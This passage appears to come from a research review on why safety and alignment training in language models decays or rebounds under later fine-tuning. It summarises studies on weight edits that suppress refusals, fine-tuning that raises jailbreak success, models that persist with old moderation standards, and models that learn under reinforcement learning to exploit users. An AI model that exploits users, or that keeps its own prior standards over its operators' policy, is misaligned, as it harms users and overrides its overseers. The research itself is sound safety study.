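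Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a compressor of limited capacity, which has to store both the pretraining text and the alignment examples. Since there is far more pretraining text, capacity saves more bits when it goes there. They then add a small third dataset, which represents later fine-tuning, and work out how quickly the model's fit to the other two changes. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

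```
change in fit to alignment data       size of pretraining data
---------------------------------  ≈  ------------------------
change in fit to pretraining data     size of alignment data
```

If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates about a million times as fast during further training as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the stiffer spring less. The larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring.

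The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, whereas real training uses them one after another, and recent examples count for much more than their share of the total. InstructGPT's training data were tiny compared with any pretraining corpus and still changed how the model behaved. A small dataset used later can undo the alignment for the same reason, without any special pull towards the base model.

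Ji and colleagues' theory involves base probability only indirectly, through the assumption that the alignment data and the pretraining data have distinct and independent distributions. If the alignment examples resembled ordinary text, the model's fit to that text would help preserve them. That would agree with Feng and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model forgot less of the material that was familiar to its base model.

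### Tests of resistance and rebound

The theory predicts that a base model resists alignment and that an aligned model rebounds. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models in three equal steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on text from later copies, and later copies on text from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier text gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three datasets. The gap was sometimes clear (for example, 0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

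A lower loss is weak evidence of a pull, because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier copies wrote less varied replies, those replies would be easier for any model to imitate.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models given more of the first training had better scores than the others at the start, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. After the initial drop, the scores levelled off. The drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

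A steep drop alone is weak evidence, because a model that starts with a higher score has further to fall. The more heavily trained models also ended up worse, which is better evidence because a higher starting score can't explain it. Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that the model has come close to its pretrained distribution, but a score would also level off as it approached its lowest possible value.

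Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of movement towards the base model in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned safety-trained Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. Separate versions used the examples with the largest gradients, examples with mid-sized gradients, or a random selection. The table shows how often attacks on the models' safety succeeded afterwards, and the KL divergence from the base model and from the safety-trained model. Before this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen and 3.2% on Llama.

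| Model | Gradients | Successful attacks | Divergence from base model | Divergence from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Largest | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Middling | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Largest | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Middling | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

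Training on the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety and left both models closest to their base models. A gradient tends to be large when the model gives the target text a low probability, so this extends the earlier finding that training on tokens the model currently considers unlikely causes more forgetting. Many of these examples were questions with very short answers, which the safety-trained model would have answered at length.

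That detail suggests a simpler explanation than elasticity. If bare answers are closer to a base model's writing than to a chat assistant's, training on them would move the model towards its base even if it had no tendency to return there. Bach and colleagues looked for that tendency in the weights and found only modest support for it. In the last layer, the largest gradients pointed back towards the base weights slightly more than mid-sized ones did, but the middle layers showed no difference.

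### A rebound that doesn't refer to the base model

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of why alignment reverses. They define a model's alignment score, S, as the probability that its reply to a prompt counts as aligned, averaged over prompts. They then calculate how S changes after one small step of supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest case, there is one prompt, each reply is a single token, and training on one token affects others only through the softmax. The change is

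```
change in S  ∝  S · (1 − S) · ( driving force + rebound force )

driving force  =  Σ d(y)·a(y)  −  Σ d(y)·b(y)
rebound force  =  −S · Σ a(y)²  +  (1 − S) · Σ b(y)²
```

Here d(y) is the share of the training data with reply y, a(y) is the probability of y among the model's aligned replies, and b(y) is its probability among the other replies. The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its other replies. The rebound force pulls S down when the model is mostly aligned and up when it is mostly misaligned.

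The sums of squares measure how concentrated the model's replies are on a few wordings. If the model always uses the same aligned reply, the sum of a(y)² is 1, and if it spreads its aligned replies evenly over ten wordings, the sum is 0.1. If S is 0.9 and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten wordings, the rebound force is −0.89 with a single aligned wording and −0.08 with ten. A model that has learned one stock refusal is therefore easier to push back toward misaligned replies than one that refuses in many ways.

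This formula does not include the base model. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the data and lowers the probability of those the model currently predicts, and the rebound force is the lowering part of that update. If the training data match the model's own replies exactly, the increases and decreases cancel and S does not change. An apparent return to the base model may therefore be an ordinary effect of new data that favour other replies.

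The factor S · (1 − S) complicates the claim that well-aligned models revert faster. Suppose the model has one aligned reply and one misaligned reply, and later training shows only the misaligned one. The forces sum to −2S, so the change in S is proportional to −2S²(1 − S). This expression is −0.02 at S = 0.99 and −0.30 at S = 0.67, so S initially falls about 15 times more slowly in the more strongly aligned model. Huang and colleagues stress that strongly aligned states face a stronger rebound force, but in this case the small value of S · (1 − S) more than cancels it, so a larger margin in favour of the aligned reply should delay the reversal.

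The researchers used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B with a little instruction training. They trained the models on 8,192 examples of safe replies and then on unsafe ones, and the safety gains quickly disappeared however long the first stage had lasted. Models that had learned to give harmful advice also returned to normal after a few training steps on good advice, so bad behaviour was no more stable than good behaviour.

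To test the effect of narrowness, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe reply: a single fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, natural replies from another model, and those natural replies rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical. Models trained on more varied replies were safer, and they lost safety more slowly from a given level of safety, whether the second stage of training used unsafe replies or ordinary instructions.

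This result fits poorly with the idea that unlikely text makes behaviour fragile. The base model is presumably less likely to write a refusal in verse than a stock apology, yet the behaviour trained on the set that included poetic refusals lasted longest. But Huang and colleagues did not measure base probabilities. They also couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments test only the direction of the formula's predictions.

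*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) also suggests that narrow training data, rather than distance from the base model, makes skills fragile. One model trained on repeated solutions reasoned worse than the base model after a later stage of training. Its mathematical ability recovered after more training on format alone. Another model in the study had moved far from its base, but its skill did not become fragile.

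### What remains after a reversal

Huang and colleagues found that a model that loses a trained behaviour during later training does not have to relearn it from the beginning, so the later training has not fully returned the model to its earlier state. They took models whose safety rate had fallen back to within half a percentage point of its original level and trained them on the safe replies again. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. The same happened with film reviews and with harmful advice. A model that had learned misconduct and then been trained out of it could therefore return to it after a few training steps.

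They explain this by how safe replies are distributed across wordings, which the alignment score does not measure. Suppose 30% of a model's replies are safe, spread evenly over 20 wordings, and the training data always use the same one. That wording accounts for 5% of the safe replies, so the driving force is 0.05. After training and reversal, 30% of replies are safe again, but that wording now accounts for 60% of them. The score is the same, but the driving force is 0.6, twelve times as large. The part of the rebound force that opposes it also grows, but only from 0.015 to about 0.11.

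The models' probabilities support this. In one run with Gemma, the original safe replies had a geometric mean probability per token of 25% under the base model. In models whose safety had returned to its starting level, the figure was 32% after the shortest first round of training and 35% after the longest. A rise from 25% to 35% makes a 200-token reply about 10²⁹ times more likely, although the model behaves no more safely.

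Part of that rise may come from the second stage of training. Training on negative film reviews, for example, also teaches a model how people write film reviews, which makes positive ones more likely too. Most of the rise for reviews had already occurred in the models with the shortest first stage. Only the further rise in models with a longer first stage clearly reflects what they kept from it. This further rise was small for reviews, larger for safe replies, and erratic for harmful advice.

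*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between behaviour and ability using text from an artificial grammar. After pretraining, the researchers removed some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on text that followed the rest. The models soon stopped using the removed rules in their own output. They could still make correct predictions when given text that followed those rules, and lost that ability only after much longer training.

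A pull towards the pretraining distribution could explain why the behaviour fades, but not why more of it remains after longer training. These residues also mean a behavioural test can miss differences in models' histories. Two models with the same refusal rate may need very different amounts of training before that rate changes.

### Behaviour that returned by another route

Even when old behaviour comes back, the weights may not have returned to their old values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and another made replies shorter. They then trained the edited models on ordinary data and checked both the models' behaviour and the edits to their weights.

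| Measure, average of five models | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the first edit's effect on refusals, and RLHF removed 2%. But no run reversed more than 0.79% of the weight edit itself. Training changed the weights nearly three times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but very little of that change moved them back towards their original values. The models seem to refuse through another mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

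Refusals came back even though only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples contained one. This does not fit well with a simple version of elasticity, because refusal comes largely from later training, so the models were moving back towards their instruction-trained behaviour rather than towards the base model. Refusals may have returned so readily because the edit suppressed them without removing everything that supported them, just as reversed models in the relearning experiments kept traces of their first training.

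The experiment also shows that trained behaviour can be lost even when the weight change that produced it remains. When quantization erased most of the weight change from Yuan and Yuan's refusal training, the trained refusals disappeared too. Here the weight change remained but most of its effect disappeared, so checking the weights alone can't confirm that the behaviour has survived.

### Whether some decisions are too persistent

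Trained behaviour can also last longer than people want. An online platform may have good reasons to set its own rules on what to remove, and a model that keeps applying its earlier standards would not follow them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei tested whether models do this in *Alignment Inertia* (September 2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models decided whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts, first without rules and then under a more permissive or a stricter policy.

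For the permissive policy, the researchers looked at items the model had initially removed, and for the stricter policy, they looked at items it had initially allowed. They counted how often the model changed its decision and called the failures to change "alignment inertia".

| Model and material | Changed under permissive policy | Changed under stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical claims | 69.4% | 10.2% |
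| Mistral, medical claims | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama, posts | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral, posts | 73.4% | 58.1% |

When the models kept a decision, they were often confident, with an average probability between 41% and 95%. Fine-tuning on examples of the new policy did not reliably help. With the stricter policy for posts, the share of changed decisions fell after fine-tuning from 48.0% to 21.3% for Llama and from 58.1% to 11.6% for Mistral. Three of the eight fine-tuning conditions had only about a third of the planned training examples.

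These figures overstate the problem, because the measure seems to count correct decisions as failures. The items for the two policies add up to exactly 100% of the material in every case, so the stricter test included everything the model had first allowed. A stricter policy should still allow harmless posts. Of the 127 posts in fine-tuned Llama's stricter test, 99 were labelled neither hateful nor offensive, and the model still allowed 94 of them. It changed its decision on 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts. The model may change fewer decisions after fine-tuning because it has learned the policy better, rather than because it has become less responsive to policy changes.

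The remaining six posts suggest some unwanted persistence, but they are too few to show how common it is. Barreto and colleagues also estimated how much each fine-tuning example had influenced each decision. Unchanged decisions tended to be those that the new examples had influenced least. This could mean that the old standard limited the effect of the new examples, or that the new examples gave no reason to change those decisions. The estimate separated changed from unchanged decisions well in six of the eight conditions, although the paper incorrectly states seven.

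### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree most on whether more training makes behaviour easier to reverse. Ji and colleagues found that it did, Huang and colleagues found that behaviour reversed quickly however long the first stage lasted, and OpenAI's heavily trained model resisted reversal better than its predecessor. One difference between the studies is how they increased training. Ji and colleagues added new examples, while Huang and colleagues added steps on a fixed set and used very low learning rates so that they could follow the changes closely. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model's own replies across many subjects, which probably left it with more varied good replies than either set of fixed examples would. According to the rebound formula, that variety should make the behaviour harder to reverse.

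The measures differ too. One group averaged safety scores from a grading model, another counted the share of safe replies, and OpenAI looked at subjects far from the harmful training. On the health evaluations, which that training targeted directly, OpenAI's model lost nearly as much as its predecessor. The Llama and Gemma experiments are more like these health evaluations than the ones where OpenAI's model did well.

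Studies also disagree about whether further training on ordinary, harmless data erodes safety. It did in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Bach and colleagues, but Tice and colleagues' models kept their good conduct through further training on multiple-choice questions and programming. Tice and colleagues had first fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, compared with 8,192 examples in the rebound experiments. They also tested choices between two described actions, whereas the other two groups tested replies to harmful requests, where the first few words can determine the rest of the reply.

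The type of later training explains some of the remaining differences. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models further on new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning clearly shifted 18 of 60 alignment measurements, while reinforcement learning with automatic checks moved them by an average of only 1.53 percentage points. Similarly, RLHF left the suppressed refusals in the edited models almost unchanged. Glass and colleagues caution that their two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the method.

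Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model samples, which is likely why earlier safety training can protect a model during it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls safety training a buffer for this reason. In one of its environments, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit users in harmful ways, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The safety-trained models rarely produced a harmful reply, so there was little for training to reinforce. This protection did not appear in every environment and depended on the environment's design.

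The same mechanism can preserve bad behaviour. After the edit, Glass and colleagues' models refused only 6% of harmful requests on average, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 1%, so RLHF would seldom have had a refusal to reward. Supervised fine-tuning supplied refusals whether or not the model would have written them. In later RLHF-style training, a behaviour is protected to the extent that the *current* model rarely samples the alternative. This can protect even a behaviour that was unlikely under the base model, once training has made it common.
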